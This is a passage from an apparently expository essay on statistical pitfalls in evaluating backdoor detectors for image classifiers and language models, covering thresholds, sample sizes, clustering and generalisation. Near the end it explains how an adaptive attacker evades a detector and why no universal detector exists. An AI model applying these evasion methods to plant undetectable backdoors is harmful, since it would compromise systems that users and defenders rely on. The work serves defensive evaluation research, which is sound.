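1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted probability of ending up with a threshold whose false positive rate exceeds α. The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as n grows. With the default of 1,000 clean inputs, α = 5% and δ = 5%, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. The threshold therefore has to lie above about 99.3% of the clean scores, which leaves about seven of the 1,000 above it. This gives at least a 95% chance that the true false positive rate is no more than 5%.

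The margin is conservative and requires a lot of data. If δ is 1% instead of 5%, the margin grows to 5.1 points, which exceeds the 5% target. The method then sets the threshold at the highest clean score, and the theorem no longer guarantees the 5% target. Even with δ at 5%, guaranteeing a 5% target requires at least 738 clean inputs.

The theorem also requires the clean scores to behave like independent draws from the same distribution as future clean scores, which can be hard to ensure. Xian and colleagues score an input by how far its internal features lie from the average of the clean inputs, adjusted for how the features vary together. The procedure they describe uses the same clean inputs to estimate this average and variation and to set the threshold, so a new clean input will tend to look more unusual than the ones used to set the threshold.

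This effect can be large. Xian and colleagues use ResNet18, a common image network with 512 such features. If the features were normally distributed and we estimated their variation in the ordinary way from 1,000 inputs, a new clean input would score about twice as high on average as the original 1,000. They recognise that the ordinary estimate is unstable and could distort the false positive rate, and they use a more stable version. Their measured false positive rates closely matched the targets on two image datasets, so the effect seems to have been small in their experiments. Using separate clean inputs for the two steps would remove it.

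A guarantee on the false positive rate doesn't show how many backdoors a detector catches. A detector that outputs random numbers can have a valid 5% threshold, but it will also flag only about 5% of triggered inputs. Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a true positive rate without assuming something about the backdoor. On a traffic sign dataset, their detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against BadNets but only 0.71 against TaCT, although the same false positive guarantee applied to both.

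### Fifty clean prompts

UNMASK, a detector by Wang, Lin and colleagues, shows how a quantile threshold works with much less data. It hides each token of a prompt in turn and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes. It also measures how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the hidden token. A trigger should score high on both measures, since it controls the answer and has little to do with the surrounding text. UNMASK multiplies the two measures for each token and uses the highest product as the prompt's score.

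The method sets each model's threshold using 50 clean prompts and a target false positive rate of 5%. Five percent of 50 is 2.5, which the method rounds up to 3, so it uses the third-highest score as the threshold. A new clean prompt should therefore score above the threshold with probability 3/51, or 5.9%.

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this on models without a backdoor and measured false positive rates between 5.2% and 7.6% in eight settings. The average was 6.3%, close to the expected 5.9%. All eight rates are slightly above the nominal target, and the rounding explains much of that. Using the second-highest score as the threshold would have lowered the expected rate to 3.9%.

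A user who sets the threshold at the third-highest score from a single set of 50 prompts still has about an 11% chance of a true false positive rate above 10%.

The paper's main result is that UNMASK catches 99.3% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate. The researchers took the thresholds for this figure from the test prompts themselves, which is a mild form of tuning on the test data. When they took thresholds from separate clean prompts instead, accuracy was between 94% and 97% on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. A detector that caught every trigger with a 5.9% false positive rate would be 97.1% accurate, so the tuning seems to have made little difference. UNMASK separates most triggered prompts from clean ones so widely that the exact threshold hardly matters for them.

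All of these error rates are for individual prompts. The paper also describes flagging the model as backdoored when UNMASK finds a trigger candidate, and this would cause far more false alarms. Suppose someone sets the threshold on 50 clean prompts and then runs 50 more through a clean model. None of the new prompts raises an alarm only if the three highest of all 100 scores belong to the first 50, which has a probability of

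50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 ≈ 12%

So there is an 88% chance that at least one prompt will make this clean model look backdoored. Deciding whether the model as a whole is backdoored requires a separate threshold from the one used for individual prompts, and that threshold should be set on clean models.

### When new clean cases differ from the old ones

The calculations for the highest clean score and for quantiles depend on exchangeability, meaning that before we see the scores, the new clean case is as likely as any earlier one to have any given rank. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition.

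A new training recipe can break it, as it did when Khilar's detector flagged two clean models trained at a lower learning rate.

A modest shift in clean models' scores can greatly raise the false positive rate. Suppose clean models from one recipe have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 then gives a false positive rate of 5%. If a second recipe raises the mean by 1 and changes nothing else, the same threshold gives a false positive rate of 26% for that recipe's clean models. Scoring another thousand clean models from the first recipe wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the first recipe's threshold more precise.

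The tester could add clean models from the second recipe and set the threshold on the mixture. The 5% false positive rate would then hold on average for new clean models drawn from the two recipes in the same proportions, but the rate could be well above 5% for one recipe and below it for the other. If the tester knows which recipe produced the suspect model, a separate threshold for each recipe is better, though it requires more clean models.

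Input-level detectors can have similar differences between groups of prompts. Wang, Lin and colleagues checked whether UNMASK's false positive rate depends on prompt length, using 250 clean prompts to set the threshold and 250 others to test it. The rate was 4.6% overall, 2.4% for the shortest fifth of the prompts and 7.0% for the middle fifth. Some of this variation may be chance, and the rate didn't rise steadily with length. But a service that received mostly prompts of one length could have a rate noticeably different from the average.

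UNMASK's thresholds for 40 backdoored models ranged from 0.018 to 1.348, a factor of 75, so a threshold set on one model could be useless on another. UNMASK avoids this problem by setting a new threshold for each model it checks. An operator can do that with 50 ordinary prompts, which serve as the clean cases.

The tester can't recalibrate a model-level detector on the suspect in this way, because nobody knows whether the suspect is clean. The tester has to find or train clean models that resemble it. If the suspect came from a public repository with no record of its training, the tester may be unable to tell whether the clean models resemble it.

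### High AUROC with few detections

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold because it averages over all of them. That average includes thresholds with false positive rates that no one would accept in practice, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few backdoors at a useful threshold.

As an extreme case, suppose a test includes 100 clean and 100 backdoored models. Ten of the clean models score higher than every backdoored one, and the other 90 score lower than every backdoored one. A random backdoored model outscores a random clean one 90% of the time, so AUROC is 0.90. But a user who accepts at most five false alarms has to set the threshold above at least five of those ten high clean scores. Every backdoored model scores below that threshold, so the detector catches none of them.

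The effect is milder but still large with well-behaved scores. If clean and backdoored scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 implies the following:

| False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 22% |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many triggered inputs at a low false positive rate. Wang, Lin and colleagues adapted seven existing methods to a new kind of language model and compared them with UNMASK. On one model, ConfGuard had an average AUROC of 0.946 across eight backdoors but caught only 50% of triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate. In another setting, IMBERT had an AUROC of 0.892 and caught 27%.

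The detector with the higher AUROC can be the worse choice for a user with a strict limit on false alarms. On the model where ConfGuard had an AUROC of 0.946, ONION, which looks for words that make a prompt less natural, had an AUROC of 0.908. But at a 5% false positive rate, ONION caught 59% of triggered inputs and ConfGuard caught 50%.

A paper should report the true positive rate at a false positive rate low enough for the intended use, and include enough clean cases to measure that rate. With 20 clean models, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 5%, so the test cannot measure how a detector performs at 1%.

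### Calibrated thresholds and calibrated probabilities

"Calibrated" can also describe probabilities. A calibrated threshold has a known false positive rate, while a detector's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the models it rates as 80% likely to be backdoored really are. A detector can have either property without the other.

UNMASK has a calibrated threshold, but one of the numbers inside it looks like a probability and isn't calibrated as one. This is its measure of how poorly the rest of a prompt predicts a token:

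independence = m / (m + c)

Here m is the probability the model assigns to the token when the whole prompt is hidden, and c is the probability when it can see the rest of the prompt. If m is 1% and c is 0.1%, the result is 0.91. Wang, Lin and colleagues derive the formula as the probability that the token is independent of its context, starting from even odds. But they say this hypothesis is only a reference point and doesn't model how attackers choose triggers. An unusual but harmless word could also get 0.91, so the result doesn't mean there is a 91% chance that the token is a trigger.

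This doesn't harm the threshold, which depends only on the order of the scores. If we squared every UNMASK score, the third-highest clean score would be squared too, and the detector would flag the same prompts.

Calibrated probabilities also depend on the base rate. If a developer fits them on a collection in which half the models are backdoored, the probabilities will be far too high in a repository where backdoors are rare. But a calibrated threshold will have the same false positive rate in that repository, as long as the clean models there resemble the ones the developer used to set the threshold.

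## How many models a test needs

Suppose a laboratory fixes a detector's threshold, runs the detector on 20 new clean models and gets no alarms. The measured false positive rate is 0%. But a detector with a true rate of 10% would also raise no alarms on 20 clean models about one time in eight, so this result can't rule out a rate of 10%.

### Zero false alarms

If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of no alarms on n independent clean models is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

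(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean cases, none flagged | Upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
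| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) brought the rule to doctors' attention. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations. None of the surgeons had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the upper limit for this risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

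A single false alarm among 20 clean models raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate from 14% to 22%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models if none sets off the detector, but 93 if one does.

The formula applies only if the laboratory chose the threshold without using these clean models. If it set the threshold at the highest of their scores, the earlier result of 1/(m + 1) applies instead.

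The rarer backdoors are, the lower the limit has to be. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test's false positive rate is 0 in 13,000, every positive result is correct. If the rate is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% are. Few backdoor researchers could test close to 13,000 clean models, and even that many would be too few to show how reliable a positive result is for a condition this rare.

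### Seventeen detections out of 20

Detection rates are uncertain too. If a detector catches 17 of 20 backdoored models, the exact 95% interval for its true positive rate runs from 62% to 97%. The lower end is the rate at which the detector would have a 2.5% chance of catching 17 or more, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching 17 or fewer.

The more familiar formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

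rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

For 17 out of 20, this formula gives a 95% interval of 69% to 101%, which includes impossible values. For no alarms among 20 clean models, it gives 0% to 0%, which would mean the detector never raises a false alarm, and 20 models are too few to show that. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) Even with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

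Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice and prefer the Wilson interval, which runs from 64% to 95% for 17 out of 20. Reporting an interval at all matters much more than which of these two a paper chooses. Standard software usually gives two-sided intervals, and the exact two-sided upper limit for 0 out of 20 is 17%, compared with 14% for the one-sided limit. Both are correct, but a paper should state which one it uses.

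*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to combining several pessimistic limits, because the result is more pessimistic than the stated 5%. With 17 of 20 backdoored models caught and no alarms on 20 clean ones, combining the pessimistic ends of both two-sided intervals would mean that the ratio that measures an alarm's strength could be as low as 0.62/0.17, or about 3.7. The objection is fair, because the laboratory would have to be unlucky with both groups of models at once for the ratio to be that low.

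*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues for using the whole range of plausible rates instead of one cautious limit. If we treat every value of both rates as equally likely before the test, there is a 95% chance that the ratio is above about 6. But this answer depends on the starting assumption. For 0 alarms out of 20, treating all rates as equally likely gives an upper limit of 13%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption, gives 9%. With 299 clean models, the choice of assumption would make little practical difference.

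### What counts as one case

All of these calculations require independent cases. Suppose a laboratory tests an input-level detector on 20 responses from a model, four to each of five prompts. If the detector reacts mainly to the prompt, the four responses to a prompt will usually get the same verdict, and the last three add little information.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the correlation within a cluster, ρ. Here each prompt is a cluster. With n results in clusters of k, the effective sample size is

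n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper limit if there are no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20/1 = 20 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20/2.5 = 8 | 31% |
| 1 | 20/4 = 5 | 45% |

The limits in the last column are approximate when ρ is between 0 and 1, but they show how much ρ matters. A laboratory that saw no false alarms in 20 responses couldn't estimate ρ from its results either, because its verdicts don't vary. The cautious choice is therefore to count five cases.

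Counting repeats as independent cases is a mistake that ecologists call pseudoreplication. It is common in tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed DROP, a reading test in which many of the 9,622 questions share a passage. Allowing for this tripled the standard error, so the questions carried about as much information as a thousand independent ones.

What counts as one sample depends on the claim. Five hundred varied prompts can give a precise false positive rate for prompts on one model, but they count as a single sample if the claim is about models. Rerunning a detector on the same model with a different random seed shows how stable its result is for that model, but not how the detector would behave on another one.

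Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, test an input-level detector for backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that people download to customise a language model. Their detector looks for brief spikes in an adapter's internal activations. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts containing triggers, and they give a standard error of 0.11 percentage points. That is what the usual formula gives for 12,475 independent prompts:

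√(0.9849 × 0.0151 / 12,475) ≈ 0.0011

But the prompts came from only 75 adapters, about 166 each. If the correlation between verdicts within an adapter were 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 710 and the standard error about 0.5 points. If the detector gave the same verdict on every triggered prompt for an adapter, the effective sample size would be 75 and the standard error 1.4 points.

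The test also used the same prompts for all five base models. ONION, a rival detector that uses only the text of the prompt, therefore gave identical results on all five. Its overall rate of 72.10% comes from 2,495 different prompts, each counted five times.

The main comparison holds despite the larger standard error, since 98.49% is still far above 72.10%. The larger error matters more for individual results. Several entries are 100.00% with a standard error of 0.00, based on 1,000 prompts from five adapters. This is good evidence about those five adapters, with a lower limit of 99.7% if we treat the prompts as independent. But five successes out of five give a lower limit of only 55% for the next adapter someone downloads.

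### Ten models with five seeds each

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, December 2025) shows the same problem with whole models. The paper modifies existing detectors for image classifiers. For each category, one of these detectors, MMBD, searches for an input that makes the model favour that category by as large a margin as possible. It raises an alarm if one category's margin is far larger than the others. Some categories are easy to recognise and produce large margins even in a clean model, so the modified version, MMBD-CSO, penalises the search for using a category's ordinary features. Any large margin that remains is more likely to come from a trigger.

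They trained ten clean models on each of three image datasets, and ten backdoored models for each attack, with randomly chosen target categories. Each detector's search starts from a random point, so they ran every detector on every model with five different seeds. They reported the percentage of correct verdicts over 50 trials for each condition. A verdict on a backdoored model counted as correct only if the detector also identified the target category.

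The clean models are a strength of this design. They revealed, for example, that the original version of the rival detector BTI-DBF flags every model. Yang and colleagues gave it a threshold to make the comparison fairer. With the lower of two thresholds, it caught 100% of the backdoors in three of the attacks on CIFAR-10 but still flagged every clean model. Without clean models in the test, its results on those three attacks would have looked excellent.

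MMBD-CSO raised false alarms in 2 of 50 trials on CIFAR-10 (4%), 7 of 50 on traffic signs (14%) and 6 of 50 on a subset of TinyImageNet, a larger collection of photographs (12%). If the 50 trials were independent, the exact confidence interval for 2 alarms would be 0.5% to 14%. But the trials used only ten clean models, each tested with five seeds, and the totals don't show how many models were flagged. The seven alarms on traffic signs could have come from seven models flagged once each, or from two models, one flagged on all five seeds and the other on two.

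In the CIFAR-10 test, a clean model that always set off the detector would have produced five alarms, but there were only two. So the detector's verdict on at least one model changed with the seed, and the correlation within models was below 1. The 50 trials therefore count as somewhat more than ten independent cases, but probably fewer than 50.

The variance of an average rate shows what the repeats achieve. With m models and k runs on each,

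variance = (B + W/k) / m

Here B measures how much the true rates differ between models, and W is the average variance between runs on the same model. Miller derives this for repeated answers to test questions, but it also applies to repeated runs on models. Increasing k shrinks only the second term, so even with unlimited seeds, the uncertainty from having only ten models stays at B/m.

Suppose the detection probabilities of backdoored models are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, as in an example Miller uses for questions.

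| Design | Standard error of the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 models, 1 run each | 15.8 points |
| 10 models, 5 runs each | 10.8 points |
| 10 models, unlimited runs | 9.1 points |
| 50 models, 1 run each | 7.1 points |

The five seeds reduce the error by about a third and take far less computation than training 40 more models. But a reader who assumes the 50 trials are independent will calculate an error of 7.1 points when the real one is 10.8.

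The same applies to perfect scores. MMBD-CSO detected several types of backdoor in 50 out of 50 trials. The lower limit on its true positive rate is 94% if the trials were independent and 74% if we count only the ten models.

Corrections for clustering work poorly when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20, significance tests meant to have a 5% error rate actually have one of 8% to 12%. With ten models, calculating one rate per model and reporting all ten is simpler and safer, and it shows readers whether the alarms come from one odd model or from many.

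Yang and colleagues also divided their models unevenly, training about 500 backdoored models but only 30 clean ones across all the attacks in the main experiments. They report a 4% false positive rate on CIFAR-10 alongside results for 19 attack conditions, but that rate comes from the same ten clean models each time. If they had dropped five of those conditions and trained clean models instead, they would have had 60 clean models, enough to show a false positive rate below 5% if the detector flagged none of them.

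### Trying many settings

Detectors usually have several adjustable settings, such as which layer to read and how strongly to weight each part of the score. Reporting only the best result from many settings makes a detector look better than it is, just as choosing the best threshold on the test data does.

Suppose a laboratory tries ten settings on 20 clean models, and each setting has a true false positive rate of 10%. Each setting then has a 12% chance of producing no alarms. If the results for different settings were independent, there would be a 73% chance that at least one setting produced none. The laboratory could report only that setting, with "0 out of 20" and an upper limit of 14% on the false positive rate, and readers could not tell from those numbers that it had tried nine others. With 200 clean models, the chance that any of the ten settings would produce no alarms is less than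 one in a hundred million.

Settings tested on the same models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller than 73%. A laboratory that doesn't know how similar they are can divide the 5% in the formula by the number of settings:

1 − (0.05/10)^(1/20) ≈ 23%

This limit holds no matter how the settings are related, but it can be calculated only if the laboratory reports how many settings it tried. Running the chosen setting once on new models is better, because the ordinary 14% limit then applies.

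Yang and colleagues report some of their alternatives, which makes it possible to judge how much selection could matter. They tried five strengths for the penalty in MMBD-CSO, each on ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack:

| Penalty strength | Clean trials correct | BadNets trials correct | Mixed-label BadNets trials correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 70% | 44% |
| 200 | 90% | 90% | 66% |
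| 400 | 96% | 96% | 70% |
| 600 | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| 800 | 90% | 96% | 68% |

The mixed-label attack also adds the trigger to some correctly labelled pictures, which makes the backdoor harder to find. They used a strength of 400 in the main experiments, which is best or tied for best in all three columns. They say they chose it to roughly balance the penalty against the rest of the detector's objective, not because it scored highest. The results are consistent with that, since strengths from 400 to 800 work about equally well. The gap between 96% and 90% on clean trials is only three verdicts out of 50.

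They also kept the strength at 400 for the other two datasets, where the false positive rates were 14% and 12%, compared with 4% on CIFAR-10. The difference could arise because 400 happened to suit the CIFAR-10 models, because the other datasets are harder, or by chance, since there were only ten clean models per dataset. Testing new CIFAR-10 models would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a small study can establish

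A small study can show that a detector's score contains a signal if the effect is large and the score was chosen in advance. Suppose a laboratory scores five backdoored and five clean models, and every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one. There are 252 ways to divide ten ranks into two groups of five, so a score unrelated to the difference between the groups would produce this result only once in 252 tries. The signal could still come from something other than the backdoor, such as different training settings. And even with no false alarms on the five clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 45%.

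Another good example is the comparison between MMBD and its modified version, MMBD-CSO, on one mixed-label attack. Across ten models with five seeds each, MMBD succeeded in none of its 50 trials and MMBD-CSO succeeded in 33. Six models could account for only 30 successes, so MMBD-CSO must have succeeded at least once on seven or more models. If the modification made no difference, a model's results would be as likely to get worse as better, and seven changes in the same direction would have a probability of about 1.6%. I don't think this is a lucky pick from many comparisons, since MMBD-CSO did better than MMBD in all 11 conditions where the attack targeted a single source category on CIFAR-10.

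A small test can also show that a detector is bad, and rejecting one that flags nearly everything doesn't take 299 clean models. One scanner labelled all 17 of Tanveer's clean models "suspicious". That result puts a lower limit of 84% on its false positive rate, so it almost certainly flags most models like them.

Showing that errors are rare, or telling two good detectors apart, takes many more models. With 20 models, the better detector could easily score lower. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true positive rate of 85% from one of 95%, a laboratory would need roughly 140 backdoored models for each detector. It would need somewhat fewer if it ran both detectors on the same models and they tended to miss the same ones.

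The formulas also require the tested models to be a random sample of the models the claim covers. If a laboratory trains 299 clean models from one recipe and sees no alarms, it can claim a false positive rate below 1% only for that recipe. For a claim about other recipes, the sample size is closer to one, the number of recipes tested, than to 299.

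## Claims that reach beyond the attacks and models tested

A detection rate, like a false positive rate, holds only for models like the ones tested. Suppose a laboratory plants 300 backdoors in one kind of image classifier, each triggered by a small patch in the image, and a detector catches 297 of them. This is good evidence that the detector catches small-patch backdoors in that kind of classifier, but no evidence that it catches other kinds of backdoor or works on other kinds of model.

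A paper overstates its result if it tests a detector on particular attacks and models but reports that it "detects backdoors in neural networks". The claim may extend the result from one attack to all attacks, from laboratory models to deployed ones, or from attackers who ignore the detector to attackers who try to evade it.

### From one attack to all attacks

When a test includes several attacks, the overall true positive rate is an average, weighted by each attack's share of the backdoored models. Suppose a detector catches 99% of patch backdoors but only 10% of those that subtly warp the whole image. If 90% of the test models have patches, the overall rate is

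0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 10% = 90.1%

With equal numbers of each attack, the average detection rate would be 54.5%. If an attacker used only warping, the rate would be 10%. The researchers chose the mix of attacks in the test but can't control which ones attackers will use, so a separate rate for each attack is much more informative than the average.

Separate rates still cover only the attacks tested. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that a typical paper uses between one and five attacks. If five attacks were a random sample of all possible attacks, catching all five would show with 95% confidence only that the detector catches at least about 55% of attacks.

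The attacks tested aren't a random sample. The two most common, BadNets and Blended (which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture), both date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021. Most of the attacks use visible triggers and change the labels of the tampered pictures. Only nine of the 183 papers report any measure of how stealthy their attacks are.

Abad and colleagues then tested about 15 published defences against five attacks in more than 3,000 experiments, using four network designs and three datasets. Most of these defences try to prevent or remove a backdoor, so the main results are the attack success rate and the ordinary accuracy with the defence in place. On CIFAR-100, the two best defences against simple triggers cut the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels of the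 tampered pictures correct, was much harder to stop. The defences that suppressed it most reduced accuracy to below 10%. The best compromise left an attack success rate of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%.

In a test on ten poisoned models, three model-level detectors, including Neural Cleanse, caught the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed Narcissus in the cases where that attack succeeded. Ten models are too few to show how often Narcissus escapes detection, but these misses are enough to refute a claim that the detectors catch every kind of backdoor.

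Testing only the hardest attacks wouldn't solve the problem. Abad and colleagues point out that a defence can do well in a difficult case and badly in an easy one. One defence left BadNets with a 93.8% success rate on CIFAR-100, although BadNets is the oldest and simplest attack in the set.

The same attack can produce very different populations of models, depending on the training settings. Yan and colleagues saw one detector's accuracy on backdoored models fall from 100% to 0% on one dataset when those settings varied. Khilar's false alarms at a lower learning rate were the same problem in clean models. A paper that names its attack but not its training settings therefore only partly describes the models it tested.

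### From laboratory models to deployed ones

Over 73% of the defences in the review were tested on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories and is closer to what deployed image models handle.

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion that these defences were tested *only* on those two datasets. The introduction's version is probably right, because they also found that most defences use three datasets, at least one of which must be something else.

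The results of these experiments depended heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, the best defence kept accuracy at about 99% and the attack success rate below 10%. On ImageNet-1K, that defence failed completely, and only one method, which works on the data before training, almost eliminated the backdoor while keeping accuracy reasonably high (between 66% and 80%). The others left the backdoor working, ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, or didn't finish in the time allowed.

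Some of these failures might have been avoided by tuning the defences. Abad and colleagues ran each one with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimated several of them. But a user who doesn't know what attack to expect has little to guide the tuning, and so may get similar results.

The TrojAI programme has the best evidence on what happens to weight analysis as models change. Reese and colleagues report results for one classifier based on weight statistics, whose AUROC varied considerably between rounds of the competition:

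| TrojAI round | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 12: malware detection I | 0.99 |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 |
| 14: reinforcement learning I | 0.99 |
| 15: natural language processing | 0.95 |
| 16: reinforcement learning II | 0.95 |
| 17: malware detection II | 0.99 |
| 18: malware detection III | 0.72 |

The method would have looked almost perfect if it had been tested only in round 12. Even a claim limited to malware detectors would have held in round 17 and failed in round 18. In round 18, the method still ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities were less accurate than giving every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor. Its cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, while the constant 50% would have scored about 0.69 (lower is better).

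Reese and colleagues also found that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, detection got worse as models got larger. They suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes, while a small model needs larger changes that are easier to see. But they advise caution about this trend because a larger model yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and because different network designs aren't strictly comparable.

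The shortage of example models is a problem. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a TrojAI round with three language tasks and three network designs for each. The round had 210 training models, but each of the nine combinations needed its own classifier, which left about 23 models per classifier. Many of the classifiers performed poorly. When the researchers added models from the much larger test set and evaluated on a separate holdout set, every classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

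So a method can appear to fail on a new kind of model only because it had too few examples. However, more data didn't remove the differences between designs. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, the detector still did better on the two less complex designs, which fits the idea that spare capacity helps hide a trigger.

A weight pattern found in one kind of backdoored model can also be absent from another. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that the weights for a trigger's target category were visibly shifted compared with those for other categories. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for this shift in language models that classify computer code and didn't find it. The paper suggests that this is because the code models were much larger, and because their triggers, such as lines of code that never run, were stealthier than the earlier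 image filters and so needed smaller changes to the weights. Since both the models and the triggers differed, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

Detectors that need no clean samples are attractive for checking downloads, because the user may have nothing but the model. Researchers had reported strong results for these detectors but had rarely tried them on pre-trained models, which are trained on a large dataset for others to use or adapt. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a benchmark of more than 30,000 models, tested existing detectors on such models, and they failed on most of them even though the attacks were common.

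The benchmark paper improves the existing methods, but serious weaknesses remain. It then introduces a new detector based on how quickly an optimisation process converges, which outperforms the others. The paper still lists unresolved problems, which is sensible, since the older detectors had also looked strong on the models their developers tried.

Negative results can also be overgeneralized. Reese and colleagues write that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". "Obsolete" is too strong for the whole family of methods. The number of possible text triggers is enormous, and TrojAI's teams needed a lot of work to move a technique from images to language, but the Microsoft scanner, which reconstructs triggers in language models, caught most of the fixed-reply backdoors in its test. That doesn't show that it would work on the largest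 models or on subtler backdoors.

### From a fixed attacker to an adaptive one

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and designs the backdoor to avoid it. Such attackers are reasonable to expect because researchers publish their detectors, often with the code. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of defences. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

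Their introduction says tests against adaptive attackers almost never happen, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure. Perhaps they mean that many of the tests were weak. They do say that considering an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defence works. The result depends on how hard the researchers tried to beat their own detector, and those who want to publish it have little incentive to keep trying.

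A confidence interval for a detection rate applies only to models from the same source as the ones tested. If an attacker reads the paper and changes the backdoor, the new models come from a different source, and the detection rate on them could be anything.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a simple detector that checks the training data for a classifier whose inputs are pairs of numbers. The detector combines each example's two numbers and label into a single value, then tests whether these values have the distribution expected of clean data. An attacker who knows the formula can change the examples without changing the distribution of this value. In their demonstration, the attacker could replace about half of 150 training examples. The attack changed the classifier's decisions, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24, so the detector raised no alarm.

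Pichler and colleagues show how to construct a similar attack for any formula of this type, so switching to another such formula would still leave the detector vulnerable. They then ask whether any detector could work against every attack.

### Why no detector can catch every possible backdoor

Pichler and colleagues set up the problem as a guessing game:

1. Clean training examples, such as pictures with their labels, come from a distribution P₀.
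2. The attacker has another distribution, P_b, and replaces a fraction γ of the clean examples with draws from it. The tampered training data therefore follow P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀.
3. A fair coin decides whether the N training examples come from P₀ or from P₁, and someone trains a model on them.
4. The detector receives the model and some additional clean examples, and has to say which distribution the training data came from.

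The detector's risk is again the average of its two error rates, so random guessing gives a risk of ½. A universal detector must keep its risk below some limit for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b, without knowing which P_b the attacker chose.

If P_b could be almost identical to P₀, detection would be impossible. Pichler and colleagues rule this out by requiring the total variation distance between the two distributions to be at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With β = 0.001, it must be at least 0.999.

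They also make the detector's task easier by giving it all the training data, rather than only the trained model, and the exact P₀. If detection is impossible even with this help, it is also impossible for a detector given only the model.

For the proof, suppose there are a trillion possible training examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and draws the backdoored examples only from this list. The list contains 0.1% of the possible examples, so the clean and backdoored distributions are different enough to be allowed.

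Now suppose the training set has 1,000 examples. The attacker chose the list at random, so a draw from it looks just like a draw from the full trillion to anyone who doesn't know the list. Only repeated examples could reveal the attack, since two draws from a billion examples are more likely to match than two draws from a trillion. But even if every training example comes from the list, the chance of any repeat among the 1,000 is only about 1 in 2,000.

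For a list of length L, the proof gives

risk ≥ ½ × exp(−N² / (L − N))

With N = 1,000 and L equal to a billion, the risk is at least 0.4995, so a detector is at best barely better than guessing. This risk is an average over all the lists the attacker might have picked, so for any given detector, at least one list is at least this hard.

If the number of possible examples is infinite, the attacker can make the list as long as necessary. As the list grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the risk approaches ½ for any detector. More clean examples don't help, because the proof already assumes the detector has the exact clean distribution.

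The same problem would be easy if the attack were known. Suppose the attacker replaced a tenth of the 1,000 training examples with examples from a list, and the detector had that list. A clean training set would contain about one example from the list and a tampered one about 101, so the detector would almost never be wrong.

Real datasets are finite, since a picture has a limited number of pixels and each pixel has a limited number of values. A larger training set makes repeated examples more likely, so Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum size at which a universal detector could have a risk of 10%, with β = 0.001:

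| Dataset | Minimum number of training examples |
|---|---|
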